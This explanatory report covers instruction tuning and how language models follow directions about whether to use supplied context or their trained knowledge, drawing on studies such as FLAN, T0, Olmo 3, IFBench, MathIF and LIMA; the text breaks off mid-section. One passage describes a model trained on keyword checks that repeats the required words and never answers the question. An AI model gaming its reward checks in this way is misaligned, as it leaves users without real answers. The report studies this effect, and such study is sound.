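# Instruction tuning and how language models follow directions about using supplied information

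## What do instruction tuning, context and parametric knowledge mean?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Before this stage, the model mostly continues whatever text it gets; afterwards, it usually answers the question or carries out the request.

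Users paste documents into prompts, or a search system fetches documents for them (retrieval-augmented generation), and they may want an answer from the document, from what the model learned in training, or from both. It is hard to tell how well a model follows directions about which source to use when the document and the training agree, because the answer is the same either way. Researchers therefore test models with information that contradicts the training. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, put the sentence "The capital of France is London" into a prompt and then ask for the capital of France. "London" can only have come from the prompt, while "Paris" almost certainly came from training. The right answer depends on which source the user asked the model to use.

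### Pretraining and the base model

A language model, in the technical sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the term, is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, software picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. With "all" in place, "the" now gets 0.77. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Word" is close enough here.)

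The probabilities come from pretraining. The developer runs the network over billions of words of ordinary text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each word from the ones before. After each wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next would have scored higher. Pretraining consists only of repeating this step many times. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

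Good prediction takes more than grammar, though. A network that reliably puts "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" must have information about who wrote the book somewhere in its weights. The same is true of a network that reliably links Paris to France.

Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a lot of information but hasn't been rewarded for using it helpfully. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When prompted with "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Both outputs follow patterns in web text, where requests often appear in lists of similar requests and a fragment such as "The small dog" is usually followed by the rest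 of a sentence. Similarly, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well produce "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz sheets list similar questions one after another.

A base model may also answer the question. If "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" after it, the prompt resembles a page of frequently asked questions, where the most likely continuation is an answer. A base model can therefore look incompetent or quite capable depending on the layout of the prompt, which matters when comparing it with a tuned model.

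### Instruction tuning and its loss

For instruction tuning, developers collect instructions paired with the responses they want. A collection typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and large projects such as Google's FLAN have millions. In one example from Jurafsky and Martin, the instruction is to translate a Spanish sentence into English, and the response is "It didn't have a laundry facility." In another, the question is which woman first won a Nobel Prize and in what field, and the response is "Marie Curie; Physics".

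The model then goes through more next-word training, but it is scored only on how well it predicts the words of the response. The instruction comes before the response as given text.

"Counting" here means contributing to the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the words of the response. The loss is

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

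where p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives the second word once it has the prompt and the first word. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response, given the prompt. In an earlier draft of their textbook Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out that this is the same cross-entropy loss that pretraining uses, applied to different data.

Suppose the prompt is the one about France, the developer wants an answer from the supplied text, and the response in the training data is "It is London". With made-up probabilities:

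| Word | Probability given everything before it | Contribution to the loss (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| London | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Whole response | 0.16 | 1.83 |

Half of the loss comes from the last word, the only one that contains the answer. If training raises the probability of "London" to 0.8 and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss drops to 1.14. Software often divides the loss by the number of words, which would turn 1.83 into 0.61 without changing the idea.

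The formula has no term for where an answer came from. If the supplied text in the example were "The capital of France is Paris" and the wanted response were "It is Paris", a model could reach the same low loss by copying the word from the text or by recalling it from pretraining. Real training data also gives models many opportunities to rely on recall. Lee, Yoon and colleagues note in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that instruction-tuning datasets typically mix examples that include a supplied text with examples that have none. Even when there is a text, the model may not need it. Developers make many such examples by putting old question-answering datasets into templates like "Answer the question given the context". One that Jurafsky and Martin show pairs a passage about Beyoncé with a question about when she became popular, which a model pretrained on much of the web has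 a fair chance of answering correctly without the passage.

Two more stages usually follow. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and makes the response that a rater chose more probable and the one the rater rejected less probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the attempts that pass the check.

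Companies often release a model in a "base" and an "instruct" version, and the second has commonly been through more than instruction tuning. A difference between the two may therefore come from any of that additional training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a course on these methods, gives instruction tuning the rather modest role of teaching a model to answer in a question-and-answer format.

### Context and parametric knowledge

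The France prompt, written out in full, has three parts:

- Context: The capital of France is London.
- Instruction: Use only the text above.
- Question: What is the capital of France?

The context is text that someone has placed in the prompt for the model to use. Textbooks also use "context" for everything that precedes the next word, including the instruction and the question, but this report uses the narrower sense from here on. The instruction in this prompt tells the model whether to answer from the context, from its own knowledge, or from both. Many everyday prompts have no such instruction, and the answer then depends on the default the model learned in training.

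The labelled divisions are for human readers. The network receives one string of words, in which the label "Context:" is a word like any other. A model that treats the sentence after that label differently from the sentence after "Instruction:" learned to do so from patterns in its training data.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no context. The name comes from "parameters", the technical term that covers the weights. Papers also call it prior knowledge or memory. Asking a question without the context shows what the model's parametric knowledge contains on that point. Minder and colleagues write a(q, ε) for the answer to a question q when the context is empty (ε is the empty string), and a(q, c) for the answer according to a context c. In the running example, a(q, ε) is Paris and a(q, c) is London.

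Parametric knowledge includes out-of-date and false answers, as long as the weights reliably produce them. Sometimes a model has no single stable answer, and rewording the question produces a different one. Researchers who build tests around well-known facts tend to assume that the model has learned those facts. That assumption is safe for the capital of France but may not be for the birthplace of a minor painter. If the model has no answer of its own, it isn't overriding parametric knowledge when it repeats the answer in the context.

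### When the two sources disagree

A context-memory conflict occurs when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. The term is part of a scheme for classifying conflicts. *MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open language models are to the arguments in supplied documents, attributes the scheme to a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. The scheme calls disagreement between two pieces of context an inter-context conflict and disagreement within the weights an intra-memory conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same categories. Inter-context and intra-memory conflicts can both spoil an experiment on context and memory. For example, if one passage in a prompt names London and another names Paris, the answer "Paris" is no longer evidence that the model drew on its weights.

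The simplest measure for a set of context-memory conflicts is the context-following rate, the share in which the model gives the context's answer. If a test has 100 conflicts and the model gives the context's answer in 62, its own in 30, and something else or a refusal in 8, the context-following rate is 62%. The other 38% is not all reliance on memory, because it includes the 8 cases where the model gave some other answer or refused.

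Published measures are close to this but don't quite match it. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024), a study of how reliance on context changes during instruction tuning, reports a "counterfactual accuracy", which records whether the context's answer appears in the output, and a "parametric accuracy", which records whether the answer from pretraining appears. A reply such as "The text gives London, but the capital is Paris" contains both answers, so it could presumably score on both measures. It is also arguably the best reply if the user gave no instruction about sources, but a single rate cannot show that.

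Models should sometimes rely on the supplied context and sometimes on their parametric knowledge, so a high context-following rate is not necessarily a good result. Context can be the better source when it is newer than the training data. For example, Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. A model whose training text stops in 2018 would answer Bujumbura from memory, but a user who supplies a recent encyclopedia entry wants the answer Gitega. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a prevalent cause of disagreement between context and memory.

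In the other case, the document is wrong. The sentence about France is an example, whether it got into the prompt through a typing error or because somebody planted it. A user who wants to know the capital of France, not what the passage claims, is better served by "Paris".

These two cases look alike because in each, the prompt names one city and the model's weights favour another. A fixed rule, whether always follow the text or always follow memory, gets one of them wrong. The document's date might help, as might the plausibility of the claim, since countries do move their capitals but are unlikely to move them to another country's capital. Otherwise, somebody has to tell the model which source to use.

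What the user wants can also change while the document stays the same. Minder and colleagues imagine a reader who asks a model for the main argument of a newspaper opinion piece, which the model should take from the article. The reader then asks what critics would say about the argument, and a model that relies only on the article may repeat its misleading claims as fact. They use this example to argue that users should be able to specify whether a model relies on context, and that models should be scored on pair accuracy, which requires a correct answer both when the model is told to use the context and when it is told to ignore it.

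### Attention

Almost all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture, and the part of a transformer that matters most for using a context is attention. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise, and predicts the next word from the vector at the last word of the prompt. That vector has to include information from elsewhere in the text. *Transformers (II)*, a set of course slides by O'Connor (2025), gives the examples of "are", which has to agree with a plural subject such as "The keys", and "bank", which means the side of a river or a financial institution depending on the words around it. An attention head moves such information from earlier words to the word the network is processing. It gives each available word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes a weighted mixture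 of information from those words to the current word's vector. A layer has many heads, and after training some have recognisable functions, such as linking "her" back to an earlier "she". In the France prompt, a head at the last word might put a weight of 0.7 on "London" and spread the remaining 0.3 over the other words, which would push the prediction towards "London". "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the network has to produce it from its learned weights, and the final prediction depends on which of the two contributions is stronger. Researchers can add up how much attention falls on the context, or they can replace a head's output and see whether the answer changes. Only the second method tests cause and effect. Goyal and colleagues, who track the attention that falls on the context during tuning, expressly draw no causal conclusion from it.

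## How does instruction tuning make a model follow instructions it has not seen?

Instruction tuning trains a model to give the right responses to the instructions in its training data, but users write different ones. The training loss does not guarantee that practice at translating sentences and labelling film reviews will help a model summarise a contract, so researchers had to test whether it does. The best-known early experiment, at Google in 2021, produced a model called FLAN (Finetuned Language Net).

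### FLAN

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights that Google had pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Writing a large set of instructions from scratch would have taken a lot of resources, so they reworded 62 published datasets as instructions. Several of these datasets test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An original example consists of two pieces of text and a label. The reworded version might contain a paragraph about a German singer, a question about whether the paragraph supports the conclusion that people on television disliked him, a list of permitted answers, and the expected answer, "Yes".

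The researchers wrote ten wordings for each dataset. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive. The training software picked a wording at random for each example and used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Instruction tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

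To test whether FLAN could follow unseen instructions, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into clusters by type of task, removed a whole cluster, tuned the model on the rest and tested it on the cluster they had removed. Removing only some examples or datasets would not have been enough, because training on one collection of film reviews largely prepares a model for another. They repeated the process for each cluster they wanted to test, so "FLAN" is a set of models, each tuned with a different cluster left out. When they tested inference, they also removed the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar.

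They compared FLAN with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were given only the request (zero-shot), and on 10 datasets it won even when GPT-3 was also given some worked examples (few-shot). These counts slightly overstate FLAN's advantage, since they use whichever wording did best on a small development set. The scores below average over all the wordings and compare FLAN with its own base model, which better isolates the effect of the tuning.

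| Type of task, absent from the tuning | Dataset | Base model, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from French to English | WMT'14 | 7.2 | 35.5 |
| Questions with a passage | MultiRC | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| Yes/no questions with a passage | BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| Questions without a passage | TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.0 |
| Natural language inference | ANLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
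| Choosing how a paragraph continues | HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 |

(Higher is better throughout. The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.)

The base model tended to continue FLAN's instructions instead of carrying them out, so the researchers tested it with OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts, which look more like ordinary web text. Even so, the prompt format explains much of what the table shows. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored 55.1 on TriviaQA, about the same as FLAN with none.

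Instruction tuning doesn't help on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a paragraph. Pretraining already teaches this, so the instruction adds almost nothing. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution datasets, many of which take the same form.

FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. It had generalised to new types of standard research tasks, which is much narrower than following any instruction a person might give.

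### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues then ran ablations, experiments that change or remove one ingredient to see how much it matters.

They first varied the number of task clusters used for tuning. They held out three clusters and tuned the model on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. In a related experiment, they kept all seven clusters but used up to four datasets from each instead of one, which improved the average by almost 10%. Extra wordings for the same dataset had almost no effect. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from relying on any one wording.

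Model size also mattered. The researchers tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. The two largest got substantially better at held-out tasks, but the three smallest got worse. The researchers suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave none for new ones, but later results don't fit this guess well.

The most informative ablation removed the instructions to test whether FLAN benefited from them or only from training on many tasks. The researchers tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by its French translation, and another on inputs preceded by a label, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

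| Prompts during tuning | Prompts during the test | Inference | Questions with a passage | Questions without a passage | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Bare inputs | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Labels | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Labels | Labels | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

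The model tuned on bare inputs was not given instructions until the test, so the unfamiliar format may explain some of its deficit. In the last row, the format stayed the same, but the average of 47.0 is still 8 points below FLAN's. Even that average is slightly inflated, because the high inference score depends heavily on one dataset with only 56 test examples.

On the four datasets of questions without a passage, the base model averages 35.9. Tuning on bare inputs lowered the average to 25.5, while tuning on instructions raised it to 56.6. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the base model had the advantage of prompts in a familiar style. But it suggests that tuning on many tasks without instructions can leave a model worse at answering requests than no tuning at all.

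A plausible explanation is that tuning teaches a model to use instructions to the extent that it needs them to get a low loss on the training data. Suppose the data has news articles, and the target responses are a mix of summaries, headlines and German translations. The article alone doesn't determine which kind of response comes next, so the model can only get a low loss by using the instruction. If every target response were a summary, the model could ignore the instruction without increasing its loss.

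### Passages and memory in one mixture

FLAN includes six datasets for reading comprehension, which Wei and colleagues describe as answering a question from a passage that contains the answer. It also includes three for closed-book question answering, which they describe as answering questions about the world without such a passage. In one reading-comprehension example, a text about the landscape of Illinois mentions a mile of ice over Springfield, and the model has to judge whether "One mile" correctly answers a question about how big the glaciers were. In a closed-book example, the prompt asks which London tradition the street sweeper Henry Croft is associated with, and the model has to produce the answer, "pearly kings and queens", from its weights.

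Only the prompt indicates which of the two sources a FLAN model should use. In a loose sense, then, every FLAN model trained on both kinds of question has learned to pick a source from the prompt's wording and layout.

It's a very loose sense, though, because in this mixture the presence of a passage is enough to show which source to use. A model could do well with the rule "use the passage if there is one" and ignore any words about sources. No dataset in the list pairs a passage with a request to ignore it. By the argument above, such a mixture does little to teach a model the difference between "use only the text above" and "use what you know".

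Some of the passages, like the one about Beyoncé, aren't necessary. A model can work out that a growing plant finds its resources in dirt without reading a fact about soil, when the other options are pesticides, pay and beans.

One result does go beyond the passage rule. The version of FLAN that took the closed-book test had trained on reading comprehension but not on closed-book questions, and it still reached the 56.6 in the table. So training with passages hadn't stopped the model from using its parametric knowledge when a prompt had no passage. These datasets weren't built to test what a tuned model does when a passage is present and wrong.

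### Other collections of 2021 and 2022

Several groups tried similar methods at about the same time. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. They trained a single model with four types of task held out, instead of a new model for each type. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Unlike the count for FLAN, this one uses the median score across all the prompt wordings, not the score for the best one.

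Sanh and colleagues' results differ from FLAN's on small models and varied wordings. They found that tuning helped even a model with 3 billion weights, whereas Wei and colleagues had seen harm at 8 billion. Using an average of 5.7 wordings per dataset instead of one also raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets. They suggest two possible reasons for the difference. T0 comes from T5, a model that Google had first pretrained to fill gaps in text, which may be better preparation. Their wordings were also more varied. They collected them through an open call, from 36 contributors at 24 institutions. One contributor turned a test of paraphrases into a request from an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two questions are similar enough to merge. Sanh and colleagues did not test either explanation in the paper. Developers now routinely tune models with 7 or 8 billion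 weights and get useful assistants, so FLAN's result about size seems specific to that model family and data.

Sanh and colleagues also measured how much the score depended on the wording. On one inference task, GPT-3 scored 58.8% with one wording and close to chance with nine others, with a median of 52.96%. Tuning on more wordings made T0 less sensitive to wording on most datasets, but adding more datasets did not consistently help. This matters for instructions about sources, because "answer from the passage" and "use only the text above" ought to have the same effect.

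*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the number of tasks to more than 1,600. Its standard English split has 757 tasks for tuning and 119 unseen tasks for testing. The unseen tasks fall into 12 categories, including title generation and cause-and-effect classification (*Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions*, 2023). The task total isn't comparable with FLAN's 62 or with T0's, because the collections count tasks differently. A T0 task is a broad ability that many datasets may test, whereas a single dataset can supply several tasks in a collection like *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

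Google's follow-up, Flan-T5, increased the number of training tasks to 1,836. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of these models, it also added examples with the reasoning written out before the answer, and it came in sizes from 80 million to 11 billion weights.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, using human annotations to show and rate the behaviour it wanted rather than only rewording old datasets. Wei and colleagues note that human raters preferred InstructGPT to unmodified GPT-3. Human preference is a different standard from accuracy on a held-out dataset, and it is closer to what people mean when they say that a chatbot follows instructions.

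### A current recipe

Current training recipes combine these ideas. Outsiders can inspect the recipe for *Olmo 3* (2025) because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the training data and code along with the weights. The models come in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning, and an Instruct version for conversation.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how developers turn the base model into the 7-billion-weight Instruct version. They first tune the base model on about 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning, which they generated with the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then tune the result on about 2.2 million examples without the reasoning. After these two rounds of instruction tuning, they apply preference training on about 260,000 pairs of responses, and then reinforcement learning.

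Olmo's data also looks quite different from FLAN's. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists roughly 2.1 million examples, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 149,958 from a single set of mathematics problems. Another 136,833, or about 6.5% of the total, teach "precise instruction following", which means meeting explicit requirements such as a word limit. FLAN's developers had hoped that models would learn to follow instructions from a variety of tasks, whereas Olmo's developers also train this skill directly.

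Preference training can also reward obedience. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, the developers collected several responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 outside models and from OLMo 2 itself. GPT-4o then rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one. Instruction following and truthfulness each made up a quarter of the score. The two are compatible in most prompts, but they conflict in the example about France when the instruction is to use only the supplied text. "London" obeys that instruction but is false, and it isn't clear which response such a rating would favour.

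In the last stage, software samples several responses to a prompt, scores them with a program and makes the better ones more probable. *WildTrace* (2026), in which outside researchers reran Olmo's three stages on the released data, used groups of eight responses. Suppose the prompt asks for a recipe without commas, and three of the eight responses comply. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the group average is 0.375. Training makes each compliant response more probable because its score is 0.625 above the average, and each of the others less probable because its score is 0.375 below. (The usual method, GRPO, also rescales these differences.) If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

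Reinforcement learning of this type therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, as instruction-tuned models generally do. *VerIF* (2025) gave two tuned models 64 attempts at each prompt in a test of explicit requirements, and the success rate was over 20% higher than with a single attempt.

The order of training stages varies between developers. In the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning comes before preference training, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), and one branch of Olmo 3 goes from the base model to reinforcement learning with no instruction tuning.

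### Instructions that a program can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied how far training on checkable requirements carries over to new ones. The usual test at the time, IFEval, has 25 kinds of requirement, and even some models with 2 billion weights scored above 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on those 25 kinds, so they wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 others, such as using twice as many statements as questions. They also wrote 29 kinds for training, none of which appears in IFBench.

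A training prompt takes an ordinary request and adds between one and six requirements. If vᵢ is the result of the check for requirement i, the reward is

R = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

where mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. A response that meets two of three requirements can therefore still earn something.

Most of their experiments used Tülu 3 8B, an earlier open model from the same institute. Its developers had released a version after each stage, so the scores also show roughly what each stage contributes:

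| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Instruction tuning and preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The full original recipe, with reinforcement learning | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Preference training, then reinforcement learning on requirements | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward for general quality added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

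Instruction tuning accounts for most of the IFEval score but less than half of the best IFBench score, and the rest of each came later. This is one reason to be careful about crediting instruction tuning with all of a chatbot's ability to follow instructions.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two tests to overfitting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they deliberately chose difficult requirements for IFBench. Another of their experiments is stronger evidence for narrow learning. They trained models on the same kinds of requirement as in the test but with different numbers, for example a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. These models did worse than models trained on the range used in the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the matching range, and often better.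 Putting more requirements into each training prompt also helped, even when there were more than the tests use.

They also tested whether reinforcement learning was necessary or whether the same prompts and checks would work as preference data. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, preference training reached 76.89 on IFEval and reinforcement learning reached 85.77. The difference was smaller on IFBench, where preference training reached 25.2 and reinforcement learning reached 28.6.

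The training had a drawback, shown in the last column of the table. A program that counts keywords doesn't check whether the response makes sense. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most, and required certain words and a minimum length. The trained model repeated the required words in bold and never answered the question. Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second model that rates general quality. A response that passed the checks gained 1 point if its rating was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. They describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, but the IFBench score dropped from 44.6 to 30, erasing most of the gain on unfamiliar requirements.

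A direction to answer from the supplied text is harder to check than a ban on commas, because the answer shows whether the model obeyed only when the text contradicts what the model learned in training (a context-memory conflict). A program could then tell the two answers apart by looking for a word such as "London" or "Paris", but someone would have to build the conflict into the training data. The closest requirements in Pyatkin and colleagues' collection are to copy part of the prompt.

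### Training for reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and programming, usually by rewarding correct answers after a long written chain of reasoning. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, asked whether this weakens instruction following. Their test, MathIF, attaches one to three checkable requirements to a mathematics problem, such as answering in Chinese or using no capital letters. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement on 50.71% of the 420 prompts.

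A low score doesn't tell us that training for reasoning is to blame. Fu and colleagues therefore trained four models themselves and tested them before and after. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the largest change:

| Training | All requirements met (%) | Mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Tuning on written-out reasoning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
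| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a small reward for format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The model's mathematics improved a lot, but in the worst cases the share of prompts on which it met every requirement fell by half. That share was only 16% to begin with (67 of 420 prompts). The other three models started at 9% or 10%, and none of them lost more than nine prompts in any version of the training. All four models followed instructions poorly before this training, so the experiment is weak evidence about a well-tuned assistant.

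The evidence about length is more persuasive. Fu and colleagues found that responses with longer reasoning met fewer requirements, but this could mean that hard problems cause both. To test whether length matters, they repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's rate of meeting them rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, although its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. An instruction seems to lose some of its influence when thousands of words separate it from the answer. The same could presumably happen to an instruction about sources at the top of a prompt, although Fu and colleagues tested only instructions about format, language, wording and length.

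Two other papers report similar findings. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can lower their accuracy on tests of instruction following, including IFEval. *ReasonIF* (2025) looked at instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, and found that the best open model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Both papers, like MathIF, cover models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

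There is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. When Pyatkin and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning directly to base models, they used a prompt format that encourages reasoning before the answer. The Llama, Qwen and OLMo models scored 54.1, 53.7 and 46.6 on IFBench, while their already tuned counterparts scored between 44.6 and 45.9 after the same type of training. Reasoning therefore went with better following of unfamiliar requirements in this comparison. The results probably differ because Fu and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics, while Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded meeting the requirements. A model trained for only one of these can end up poor at the other, and Pyatkin and colleagues' Qwen model scored 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Olmo 3* included both in the training of its Think model, along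 with programming and general conversation, and reports gains at every stage.

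## Is the ability taught by the tuning or already present after pretraining?

Instruction tuning could be the source of a model's ability to follow instructions in at least three senses. It may create the ability, in which case no prompt could have produced it in the base model. It may make the ability reliable, so that a model that used to answer correctly now and then, or only when the prompt looked like a quiz page, does so nearly every time. Or it may let a plain instruction trigger the ability. A base model that has just read three examples of questions answered from a passage will probably answer a fourth the same way, whereas a tuned model should do so because the prompt contains the words "Use only the text above".

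For instructions about sources, the least plausible of these explanations is that tuning creates the ability. Answering the France question takes either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a capital, and base models can do both. Minder and colleagues also found an internal direction that controls the choice between context and memory in both base and tuned models. It is much less clear that a base model would make this choice dependably or in response to a request.

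### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which style and format to use with people.

If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. The researchers tuned Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning afterwards. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

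Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of chatbots from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, and people preferred GPT-4's response outright in the other 57% of comparisons. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because it started from the same base model as LIMA. People tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca had 52,000 tuning examples.

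Alpaca's examples came from another language model, so the quality of the data may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested quality and quantity separately on a smaller model with 7 billion weights. Training on up to 16 times as many examples from Stack Exchange did not change ChatGPT's ratings of how helpful the responses were, but filtering the examples for quality raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale.

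None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and in live conversations the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the data, it failed in 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, and LIMA had already succeeded in most turns without them. This is good evidence that tuning made an existing ability reliable.

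### Worked examples instead of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. They first had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each word, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next word. That word was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the other words only set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one answer, the two models agreed on the dog breed "Chihuahua" and on details such as its weight.

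This method makes the models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model continues text that the chat model wrote, and after "Thank you for asking! The" the most likely continuation is an answer. The chat model has already started answering, which base models often fail to do. Counting matching words also understates how much a few words can matter. "It is London" and "It is Paris" share two of their three words, but only the last word shows which source the model used.

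The second half of the work is more convincing. URIAL, their prompting method, puts a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples in front of the user's request, about 1,000 tokens in all. One example lists types of renewable energy. Another declines to help torture a friend who stole some money and offers better ideas. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses to 1,000 varied prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

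| Base model | Request in a simple template | Request with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the everyday requests in this test, then, the tuning did not create the ability to give a good answer. Three fixed examples can't demonstrate every task in the test, so a base model with URIAL has to determine from the plain words of the request whether to write a story or give advice. Tuning occasionally made answers worse. With URIAL, Mistral 7B correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name, while the tuned version denied it. But Lin and colleagues note that tuning may still be necessary for programming and mathematics, where the open models scored poorly.

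### Tuning without instructions

If a base model already connects requests with suitable answers, tuning might not need to include any requests. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by replacing every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 examples, including the conversations, with an empty string. The data then no longer links a recipe, for example, to a request for one, and the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the responses on their own.

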